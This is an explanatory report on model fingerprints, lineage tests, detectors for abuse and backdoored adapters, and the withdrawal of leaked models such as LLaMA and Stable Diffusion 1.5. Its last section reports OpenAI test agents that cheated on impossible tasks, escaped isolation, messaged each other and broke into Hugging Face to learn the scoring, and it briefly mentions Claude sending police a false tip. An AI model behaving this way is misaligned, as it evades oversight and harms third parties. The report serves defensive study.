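| Unrelated model | 0.20, 0.65, −0.48, 0.11 | −0.04 |

For the quantised copy, the products add up to 1.056 and the lengths are 1.0075 and 1.0488, so the similarity is 0.999. With a match threshold of 0.9, the host would recognise the copy and ignore the unrelated model.

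Lists of four numbers can easily resemble each other by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples about half a million numbers from each type of weight table. Two random lists of that length typically have a similarity of around 1/√500,000, or 0.0014, so chance would almost never produce a score of 0.9.

Cosine similarity works only if matching numbers are in matching positions. Some format converters change the order of the rows in a weight table and compensate elsewhere, so the model's output stays the same. If a table has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), swapping them gives (0, 1) and (3, 0). The cosine similarity between the two versions is zero, although they contain the same numbers.

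Researchers deal with this by either undoing a known reordering or comparing quantities that reordering doesn't change, such as a table's singular values. These measure how strongly the table stretches its input in each of its main directions. Both versions of the small table have singular values of 3 and 1, so a test based on singular values treats them as the same.

Another such quantity is the spread of the weights, which software can calculate layer by layer and plot as a curve. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the curves for Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison made the result look suspicious, but it didn't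 prove copying. A host that refuses an upload because of a fingerprint would need to show the uploader the same kind of comparison.

### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates between receiving an input and producing an output. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs, such as 200 sentences, and record the activations. The models may differ in the number and order of their units, so researchers cannot match the units one by one.

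The usual solution is a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the software makes a table with 200 rows and 200 columns that records how similar the model's activations are for every pair of sentences. It adjusts each table so that its rows and columns average zero, then compares the two tables, K and L:

CKA = Σ K<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ K<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ L<sub>ij</sub>²)

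This again uses cosine similarity, now applied to the tables. The order of the units no longer matters because the tables compare sentences rather than units.

CKA can be badly misleading as evidence of copying. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, calculated it for two unrelated sets of random numbers and got a score of 0.976 with 200 inputs and 8,192 units. A statistical correction reduced the score to 0.001, so the error came from the way researchers usually estimate CKA from a small number of inputs.

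The correction didn't solve the problem for real models. Seven language models that were not derived from one another still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although an earlier fingerprinting method had treated models as unrelated only if they scored below 0.5. A small Qwen model scored higher against a separately trained Qwen model (0.685) than against its own fine-tune (0.674). Models trained on similar text seem to represent it in similar ways. *FNF* (2026) also reports high CKA scores for clearly unrelated models.

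Tang and colleagues instead propose measuring how activations change from layer to layer. Their fingerprint records how much each layer changes the activations, how that change differs from the next layer's, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. They report that it distinguishes related from unrelated models and still works after fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and attacks designed to defeat it. Each fingerprint is under 0.3 megabytes, so a list of them would be easy to share.

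### Comparing outputs

An investigator who can use a model only through a website cannot inspect its weights or activations, but can still compare its answers with those of a listed model. In a simplified version of this test, both models predict the next word for 1,000 prompts. If unrelated models typically agree on 400 of them, that number would vary by chance by about 15 either way. Agreement on 470 would then be strong evidence of a connection, because unrelated models would agree that often only about three times in a million.

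Agreement on 430 would be much weaker evidence. An unrelated model would match on at least that many about 2.6 per cent of the time by chance, so an investigator who compared the model with 600 unrelated candidates should expect about 16 such results. The test has to become stricter as the number of candidates grows.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test based on these principles and its results on more than 600 models. The test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, but 5 to 10 per cent of the connections it reported were false. That error rate is acceptable for choosing what to investigate but not for automatic removal. The largest models tested had four billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have now.

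### How lineage tests perform

A lineage test is meant to show whether one model descends from another. Hosts can't rely on uploaders for this information, since more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face don't name a parent.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 13 models whose makers had documented their origins. It identified the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also reported no false connections in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

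This is a good result from a small sample. If the true false-positive rate were 2.8 per cent, a run of 107 comparisons without an error would still happen about one time in twenty. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had about 2.1 million models in January 2026. The site had 2.9 million by July, a gain of roughly 4,400 a day. Comparing each new model with a list of 100 would take 440,000 comparisons a day. A test of 107 comparisons is too small to distinguish an error rate of 2.8 per cent, which would produce more than 12,000 false matches a day, from a rate of one in 100,000, which would produce about four.

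modelDNA also missed a real descendant, SOLAR-10.7B, because it can't yet align models with different numbers of layers. SOLAR-10.7B's makers had enlarged its parent model from 32 layers to 48.

If a merged model is a weighted average of three others, its weights y are roughly α<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub>x<sub>3</sub>, where each x is the weights of one source model and the shares α add up to 1. Software can find the shares that fit best. For a merged model called Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method works only if the investigator already has the source models among the candidates. A host would also have to decide how large a share of a banned model to allow, since a small share may or may not preserve the harmful behaviour.

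*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested how well signs of ancestry survive common changes to a model, using versions of GPT-2, a small, early language model. Quantised copies and models with adapters scored at least 0.996. Full fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of the weights) lowered the scores, but not below 0.855. The test used only three original models.

Nobody has shown that a weight fingerprint withstands every deliberate attempt to disguise a model. Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. Their own claims do not cover anyone able to retrain a model on a large scale. They combine several measurements so that a disguise has to defeat all of them.

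### Adapters and retraining

Adapters need separate treatment because they are small and easy to remake. The earlier example of an adapter that depicts a particular woman involved four further files. The renamed copy has the same hash as the original, and the copy with fewer decimal places still has a high cosine similarity to it. If someone has added the adapter to its base model, an investigator can subtract the base model's weights and compare the remainder with the listed adapter. A new adapter trained on the same photographs is the hardest to recognise.

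In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) measured how much separately trained adapters resemble each other. They trained 168 adapters, three for each combination of seven image-recognition models and eight tasks, such as identifying cars or reading house numbers.

| Adapters compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same base model, same task, separate training | 0.424 |
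| Same base model, different tasks | 0.014 |
| Different base models, same task | 0.0002 |

A threshold of 0.9 would miss most retrained adapters. Lowering it to 0.2 would catch many of them, but a match would then mean only that two adapters were trained for much the same purpose, not that one is a copy of the other.

The researchers then added several adapters together and tried to detect a particular one in the mixture. They succeeded every time when the comparison was a mixture without that adapter. When the comparison mixture contained a retrained adapter for the same model and task, they detected the right one only 52 per cent of the time, using a threshold meant to limit false matches to 5 per cent.

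This is a serious weakness in a copyright dispute, where it matters whether somebody copied a file. The weakness matters less to the woman in the example, who would want the retrained adapter removed too. In her case, a similarity of 0.4 might be a useful reason for a moderator to look more closely. But recognising cars is very different from reproducing a face, and the experiment doesn't show whether two adapters of the same woman resemble each other more than adapters of two different women. A host would have to test that before choosing a threshold.

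### Shared ancestry and shared harm

A lineage test gives a high similarity score to a safe and a harmful fine-tune of the same base model. Suppose the listed model in the four-weight example is a harmful fine-tune of a base model with the weights 0.52, −0.31, 0.18 and 0.74. Somebody else fine-tunes the same base model to refuse requests for fraudulent messages, and the new weights are 0.49, −0.34, 0.26 and 0.69. The similarity between the safe model and the listed one is 0.979, so a host with a threshold of 0.9 would block both.

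Subtracting the base model's weights first changes the similarity between the safe and harmful models to −1, because training moved each weight by the same amount but in opposite directions in the two models. The similarity between the harmful model and its quantised copy falls from 0.999 to 0.91, because rounding errors are large compared with the changes made by fine-tuning.

Real fine-tunes can be even closer to their parents. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 and the fine-tune Nous-Hermes, and their tool mistook the fine-tune for a quantised copy. If a harmful fine-tune stayed that close to Llama 2, a list entry based on the fine-tune's complete weights would also match Llama 2 and many lawful models derived from it.

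Tests that compare weights can also miss a copy. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers without copying its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* reports that distillation made a student model agree with its teacher more often but left an ancestry score of only about 0.002. A distilled copy of a harmful model could behave much like the original yet escape every test of its weights.

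A family tree of models can still help a host decide which ones to check when someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to attack a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed for unrelated models. Similarity alone isn't enough to build the whole tree, because it doesn't show which of two related models came first.

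### Testing an adapter without making a picture

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, offer a way to check whether somebody made an adapter for child abuse images without generating an illegal picture. The team, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, calls its method Gaussian probing:

1. The tester attaches the adapter to its base model.
2. Image models normally turn random noise into a picture over several steps. The tester supplies the noise but no prompt.
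3. Software records the activations in selected layers over 30 steps. It never converts the result into a visible picture.
4. The software averages the recordings.
5. A classifier compares the average with those of known adapters and labels the new one as ordinary, adult or specialised in child abuse images.

For m samples of noise and T steps, the average is:

Φ = (1/mT) Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> H<sub>jt</sub>

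H<sub>jt</sub> stands for the activations the software records at step t for noise sample j. Averaging over many samples cancels out what is specific to each one and leaves the adapter's typical effect on the model.

The researchers tested the abuse adapters through organisations with legal authority to keep them, and never held the adapters themselves. They compared the abuse adapters with about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai. The method identified every abuse adapter for all three base models. The last column below gives the lowest true detection rate that would still produce a perfect result one time in twenty.

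| Base model | Abuse adapters tested | Detected | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% |

These limits assume the adapters were independent examples. If one person made several of them, the evidence is weaker, but the researchers withheld details of the adapters' origins to avoid helping anyone find them.

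An MIT news article (Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*) describes the method as 100 per cent accurate at identifying these adapters. That figure does not include false alarms. The classifier wrongly labelled 4.21 per cent of ordinary adapters for FLUX.1-dev as abuse adapters, and below 1 per cent for the other two base models. The classifier also flagged some adult adapters, but the researchers suspect that the training data for some of these may have included abuse images.

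As with photographs, false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections. If 10 of 10,000 new FLUX adapters were made for abuse, the method might find all 10 but would also flag about 420 ordinary ones. Moderators would need other evidence to tell the two kinds apart, and could then add the hashes of confirmed abuse adapters to a list such as Thorn's.

The method looks for adapters trained directly on abuse images. It doesn't address harmful abilities that arise when users combine two harmless adapters, and the researchers haven't yet shown that it works on complete base models. They present the results as evidence that the groups can be told apart, and don't claim near-perfect detection in everyday use. The method remained accurate after they rescaled the adapters' weights, but they ask for research into other deliberate changes.

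### Reading an adapter's subject from its weights

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested a simpler method that doesn't run the model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines the correction BA that an adapter adds to a weight table. In the simplest case, the correction adds γ(a · x)w to the model's activations for an input x, where a determines which inputs trigger the change, γ sets its strength, and w is its direction. The researchers extract the main direction from each layer and give these directions to a classifier.

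The researchers trained 957 harmless adapters on seven kinds of subject, including birds, landscapes and artificial faces of different ages, and used no abuse adapters. They scored the method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen adapter from the right category above one from another category. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Across the seven categories, the method scored 0.976, Gaussian probing scored 0.986, and the two combined scored 0.995. The method scored 0.993 at telling apart adapters trained on the faces of children, young people and adults, and 0.990 when the adapters' weights were rounded to four bits. When the researchers applied the age classifier to 627 adapters trained on other subjects, it made no confident errors.

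The age test can't distinguish an adapter that a parent trained on pictures of their own children from one made for abuse. A host would need a second test for sexual content, and the researchers haven't shown that the method works on adapters that combine children and sexual content. For now, the method is probably most useful for choosing which adapters a moderator should examine first.

Moderators would benefit from the help because descriptions are often too sparse to be useful. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large host and found that only 21 per cent came with a detailed training record. Another 45 per cent had records of little more than the base model, the amount of training and a trigger word.

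Other harms have received less attention. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests combining these methods with research on identifying the person an adapter depicts, which would help find adapters made for fake nudes. AI Forensics' prototype covers part of this problem by testing what editing tools produce. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) says tests of video models are largely unexplored.

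*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) applies a similar idea to language model backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular word or situation. The researchers calibrated their detector on 400 harmless adapters for each of three base models. They found that adapters with backdoors concentrate their changes in fewer directions than harmless ones do.

### Malware scanning on model hosts

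Some model hosts already check uploads for a different danger, malicious code. Model files can contain program code as well as weights, and an attacker can add instructions that run when somebody opens the file. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), Hugging Face automatically scans every upload with the anti-virus program ClamAV. It also checks for suspicious code in pickle files, a common format that can run code when opened, and uses scanners from two security companies. Kaggle, another large host, doesn't publicly document any such scanning.

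Hugging Face's practice shows that a host with millions of models can check every upload, but also that scanners can miss malicious models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, opened and ran 145,000 models from three hosts in an isolated environment and watched what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case detected it.

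Four existing scanners, which read files without running them, detected between 29 and 93 per cent of these models. The one Hugging Face uses for pickle files detected 56 per cent. The true rates may be lower, because nobody knows how many malicious models Ali and Case's tool missed.

Safer file formats remove only some of the danger. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown security holes in software that developers had promoted as a secure way to share models. Some models also need extra program code to run, and Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 collections of model files that include such code.

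Even a perfect malware scanner would not flag an adapter that makes child abuse images, because the file contains only numbers and no malicious code. To catch it, a host has to also check the model's purpose or behaviour.

### What each check costs

Few researchers give a price for a check, but some report how much time or computation it takes. The last column lists the estimated number of computers a host would need to run each check on 4,400 uploads a day.

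| Check | Work per upload | Computers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model to detect malware (Ali and Case) | 12.3 seconds (median) | 1 |
| Fingerprinting the weights of a 7-billion-weight model (Bin Adil and Aamir) | About 2 minutes, reading 100–300 megabytes | 6 |
| Gaussian probing with 512 noise samples (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | 15,360 steps, as many as for 512 pictures | About 26, with graphics processors |

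The estimate for Gaussian probing assumes that the processor takes one second to run the steps needed for one picture, or about eight and a half minutes per adapter. A host would need fewer computers in practice, because the method applies only to image adapters. For the large FLUX model, the researchers used 4 noise samples, which reduces the work to 120 steps. Reading an adapter's main directions should take even less computing power, since it requires only an ordinary processor and a file of a few megabytes.

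Downloading probably takes up most of the two minutes needed to fingerprint a model's weights, and a host that already stores the file could avoid that delay. Each fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes, so a list of 10,000 models would take up about 15 gigabytes, compared with 320 kilobytes for the same number of SHA-256 hashes.

These costs are modest for a company that stores millions of models, but reviewing the results would probably cost more. If a test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 4,400 daily uploads, staff would have 44 harmless models to examine every day, and a model takes much longer to judge than a photograph.

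## Withdrawing weights that have already spread: LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Hashes and fingerprints can help a host recognise an uploaded model, but they do not affect copies already stored on private computers. Meta ran into this problem in March 2023, when its language model LLaMA leaked. Runway, a video-generation company, took down the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, after researchers had found links to child abuse images in its training data. People could still get both models afterwards.

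### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to apply for access and accept a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on the discussion board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The package contained four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. People copied it even though it was about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

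The link was for BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another. No central host stores the file, so Meta had nobody to send a removal notice to. BitTorrent also relies on hashes, but each downloader's software uses them to confirm that it has received a true copy, not to block the file. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon offered the model. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

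Users also put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. GitHub publishes the notices it receives. In one dated 20 March, 17 days after the leak, an agent for Meta (2023) named a single repository, or project folder, called llama-dl, which helped people download the model. The agent added that most or all of its forks, which are copies under other users' accounts, seemed to infringe as well. GitHub records which repository each fork came from. Because the original and its forks numbered more than 100, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories.

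The notice could not remove the copies shared by torrent. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Meta that LLaMA was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A month later Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for the public to download, so there was little to gain from containing the original.

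### Copyright as a takedown tool for weights

Meta's agent identified the copyrighted work only as "LLaMA", with a link to a blog post, and did not say whether the claim covered the weights, the code or both. The difference matters because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

American copyright protects original expression by a human author. Programmers write code, but an automatic training process set LLaMA's 65 billion weights. A developer can reply that people selected the training data, designed the network and decided how to train it, and that the editor of an anthology can own the selection without having written the poems. The comparison is imperfect, because an editor chooses poems for their effect on readers, while engineers mostly choose whatever makes the model perform better.

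Without copyright, Meta would have to rely mainly on its licence, an agreement with the researchers who accepted it. People who downloaded the model from a torrent had not agreed to it.

However, a developer can get a file removed without a sound copyright claim, because a host that refuses a DMCA notice risks paying damages. Copyright notices can therefore remove weights from large hosts as long as nobody contests them.

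Copyright takedown notices are still a poor way to deal with dangerous models, because only the copyright owner can send one. A woman depicted by an adapter doesn't own its copyright, and its maker won't ask for its removal. Ownership can also be disputed. In an earlier dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face received a takedown request involving Stability AI and Runway, which had posted the model. *Legal issue(s)*, the public discussion on the model's page, records that Hugging Face labelled the rights as disputed, asked both companies to comment, and waited for a formal legal request before deciding whether to disable the page.

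### How one notice removed 8,100 repositories

A leak in 2026 showed how easily a copyright notice can remove too much. On 31 March a user noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, though not the weights of any Claude model. Copies spread on GitHub within hours, and Anthropic sent a notice that GitHub applied to about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then reduced its demand to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, so it no longer wanted nearly 99 per cent of the removals.

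TechDefused reports that the repository named in the notice belonged to a larger family of forks, and that GitHub took down legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), one of them belonged to a developer known as Theo and contained no leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, called the mistake accidental.

GitHub could have targeted the takedowns more precisely by searching for the hashes of the leaked files. Git, the software it runs on, identifies every stored version of a file by a hash, so this search would have found the repositories that contained the leaked files and skipped Theo's. But it would have missed rewritten code, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes a rewrite called Claw-Code that appeared after the takedowns. Fork records, like the lineage tests for models, find altered copies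 but also flag harmless relatives.

### How hash matching found abuse images in LAION-5B

The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5 began with its training data, which came from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion pictures on the public web with text describing them. LAION, a non-profit that supplies data for AI research, points out that the list contains links to the pictures, not the pictures themselves. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* adds that each entry includes a hash of the image file. LAION had filtered the list for illegal material before publishing it.

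In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, reported that the filters had missed hundreds of known abuse images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes and classifiers with a nearest-neighbour search for the entries most similar in content to a confirmed match. If a dataset stores a picture's cryptographic hash, software can check that hash against a list even after the picture has gone offline.

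LAION took the dataset offline at once and asked users to delete their copies. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset against hashes of links and images from the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other partners. According to 404 Media, it removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had found. The partners' lists therefore more than doubled the number that Stanford had identified.

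The links LAION removed made up about one in 2.5 million entries. The Decoder calls this figure an upper limit because many of the links were probably already dead. The limit holds for images the partners knew about, but the dataset could also contain links to abuse images that no hotline had seen.

People who kept the old dataset can clean it by comparing it with the new version and deleting any entries that the new version no longer contains. LAION could only ask them to do so and had no way to check who still held a copy.

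### The model came down and went back up

Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted developers to stop distributing the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit pictures, had stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the report on its training data.

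Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. An article in the AI Incident Database says people had downloaded the model more than 6 million times in the previous month, making it the most popular image generator on the site. Hugging Face told the reporters that it had not taken the model down and referred them to Runway, which had not replied by the time they published.

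By 7 September another account had reposted the model on Hugging Face, openly labelling it as an old version. When a user complained in the Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* that the original download no longer worked, somebody recommended the new page as having "the same content". Hugging Face could have recognised an identical file by its SHA-256 hash, but it had not banned the model. By deleting its own page, Runway gave Hugging Face no instruction about copies on other accounts' pages.

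The new page's download counter stood at 3.77 million in April 2025, according to Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, and Hugging Face showed 2.36 million in November 2025. If these are monthly figures like the one from before the withdrawal, downloads were about 37 per cent below that earlier figure in April and about 61 per cent below it in November. Runway's withdrawal may have contributed, since it broke software that used the old address. But people also move from old models to newer ones, so we can't tell from the counter how much of the fall the withdrawal caused. One server may also download the same model many times, so the counter doesn't measure the number of users.

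Offenders did not move on quickly. In November 2024 Thorn still found that they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than any other base model.

### From photograph to dataset to model

A hash is useful at some points between the original photograph and a newly generated picture, and useless at others.

| Item | What a hash can do |
|---|---|
| Abuse photograph on a website | Identify it, even if resized, once its perceptual hash is on a list |
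| Entry in a dataset | Find the link or picture so that the dataset's owner can delete the entry |
| Model trained on the dataset | Identify exact copies of the model file, but not the pictures used to train it |
| Fine-tune, merged model or adapter | Identify exact copies of a file that somebody has already listed |
| Newly generated picture | Nothing until somebody has verified the picture and listed it |

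Before training, somebody can delete a photograph's entry from the dataset. Training then uses billions of pictures to adjust the same set of weights, and nobody can find the hash of one photograph in those weights. Cleaning LAION-5B therefore did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The cleaning also made it harder to tell which models had used the old data. LAION's Hugging Face page for part of the cleaned dataset lists models last updated in October 2023 as "trained or fine-tuned" on that data, which did not exist until ten months later. This is probably because the old dataset's address now leads to the new one. Anyone relying on the page would wrongly conclude that those models had never used the links LAION removed.

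Retraining the model on clean data would spare victims the reuse of their photographs, but the model might still be able to produce abuse images, since a model can combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children. To prevent that, a developer would also have to filter out one of those two kinds of picture, which means removing far more than 2,236 links.

A person who can't get Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't use any of the adapters made for it, so blocking the base model avoids having to block adapters one by one. But it also disables the lawful adapters, and it doesn't work against merged models, which already contain the base model's weights in altered form.

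### The arithmetic of surviving copies

How likely is it that a withdrawn model disappears? Suppose N people have a copy, and each of them will re-upload it with probability p. The chance that one person does not is 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody re-uploads the model is:

chance of no re-upload = (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

With 5,000 copies and a probability p of one in a thousand, this is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. In the table, p stays the same and the number of copies varies.

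| People with a copy | Expected number who re-upload | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 50 | Practically zero |

A developer that notices a leak after 50 downloads has a good chance of containing it, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 was downloaded 6 million times in that last month. Even if only one in a thousand of those downloads left a lasting copy with a new person, the month would have produced 6,000 new holders.

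The result depends heavily on the assumption that holders act independently. If a threat of prosecution has an even chance of deterring everyone, and each person re-uploads with a probability of two in a thousand if it fails, the average probability is still one in a thousand. But the chance that nobody re-uploads the model rises from 0.7 per cent to about 50 per cent, because the threat deters either everyone or no one. An announcement can also have the opposite effect, as Civitai's ban did when hundreds of people organised to save the models.

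People also differ in how determined they are to keep a model, and one committed archivist is enough to defeat a withdrawal. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a group whose members keep copies of the models they think are most likely to disappear.

The same formula gives some reason to block re-uploads. Suppose large hosts check for the file's hash and stop nine attempts in ten. The probability that a given person succeeds in re-uploading it falls to one in ten thousand, and the chance that the model stays off those hosts rises from 0.7 to 61 per cent. But some people would alter the file and try again. The calculation also covers only the hosts that check, so the model might still be available by torrent.

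### Models released lawfully and judged dangerous later

The people who took LLaMA from a torrent had no permission to use it, but those who downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page had done nothing wrong, and many had built products or research on it. Open licences commonly can't be revoked, so a developer who changes its mind may have no legal claim against someone who keeps sharing the model. A leak also usually starts with few copies, while an open release is meant to produce as many as possible.

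A government could still ban an openly released model. Britain's offence for image generators depends on the maker's purpose, but a ban on a general-purpose language model that turns out to be good at breaking into computers would have to be based on what the model can do. It would also have to give innocent owners time to comply.

The best opportunity to act is therefore before release. Dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in closed models, so the delay before open-weight models catch up gives a warning period. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding the first day a public closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on a set of general tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have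 reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, which would give them, but no one else, a longer warning.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Such estimates depend on the choice of tests and comparisons. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models*, a reader calculated that one DeepSeek model was either five months or eight to nine months behind, depending on which closed models count as its equals.

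Withdrawing a model also helps only until a rival releases an equally capable one with open weights. If that is likely to happen in three months, removing the first model from every large host gains three months at most.

### Whether large hosts should act anyway

Even a short delay can help if defenders use it well. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each week that fewer attackers have such a model gives software companies another week to deliver updates. A host that removes a model for this reason should tell those companies so they know they have the extra time.

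Removal also affects people who would use a model only if they came across it. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everybody on a popular site. In July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Taking down a model's page removes it from search results and ends the one-click download. For a file that people download slowly over months, the half-life formula suggests that even a late removal prevents most of the remaining downloads from that page.

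Opponents of removal worry about false assurance. If a company announces that it has withdrawn a dangerous model, hospitals and banks may put off their own precautions, while the most capable attackers keep the copies they already have. This risk is real, but it comes from how the company describes the removal. A developer can remove a model and say that copies survive, as Meta could have done in March 2023.

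The harm to research and defence is harder to avoid. The tests that recognise abuse adapters without generating a picture run those adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the people who develop such tests need the model. Defenders may also need open-weight models. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this did not work. It recommends that security teams prepare their own open-weight model in advance. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but other companies could face the same practical difficulty.

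The benefit of withdrawing an open model also depends on how much harm the model adds. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that an accidental open release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, would have sped up cyberattacks without changing their nature. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he considered comparable, had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A few weeks later, after a wave of serious security flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). A month is a short time to judge by, since an attack may take longer to prepare and detect.

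For a model that is already public, restricting access may be better than deleting it. A host could remove the open download, block exact copies by hash, and supply the file to researchers and security teams who identify themselves. Meta's restrictions on LLaMA failed within a week because of a single leak. But Meta was trying to keep the model from everyone without approved access, while a host restricting an old model only has to make casual downloads less convenient. Another leak would add little to the copies already in circulation.

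## Incidents caused by AI agents, and the channels for reporting them

When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no photograph or model file for a host to delete. Two incidents in July 2026 tested how quickly companies could detect such harm and tell the people affected. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's model Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

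### How two companies found the same attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. A mistake in the test's design made some agents' tasks impossible. Those agents looked for ways to cheat, found a route to the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems using software flaws and login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

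*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

The dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

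| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff trace it to the test but let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of a shared software service. It takes the service offline and tells the software's maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's systems |
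| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, which its own monitoring had detected, without knowing whose AI was responsible. It has also told the police |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate the agents again |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face |
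| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Three clues connected the two investigations on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because it knew an attacker had taken them. Its staff had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account that the agents had used.

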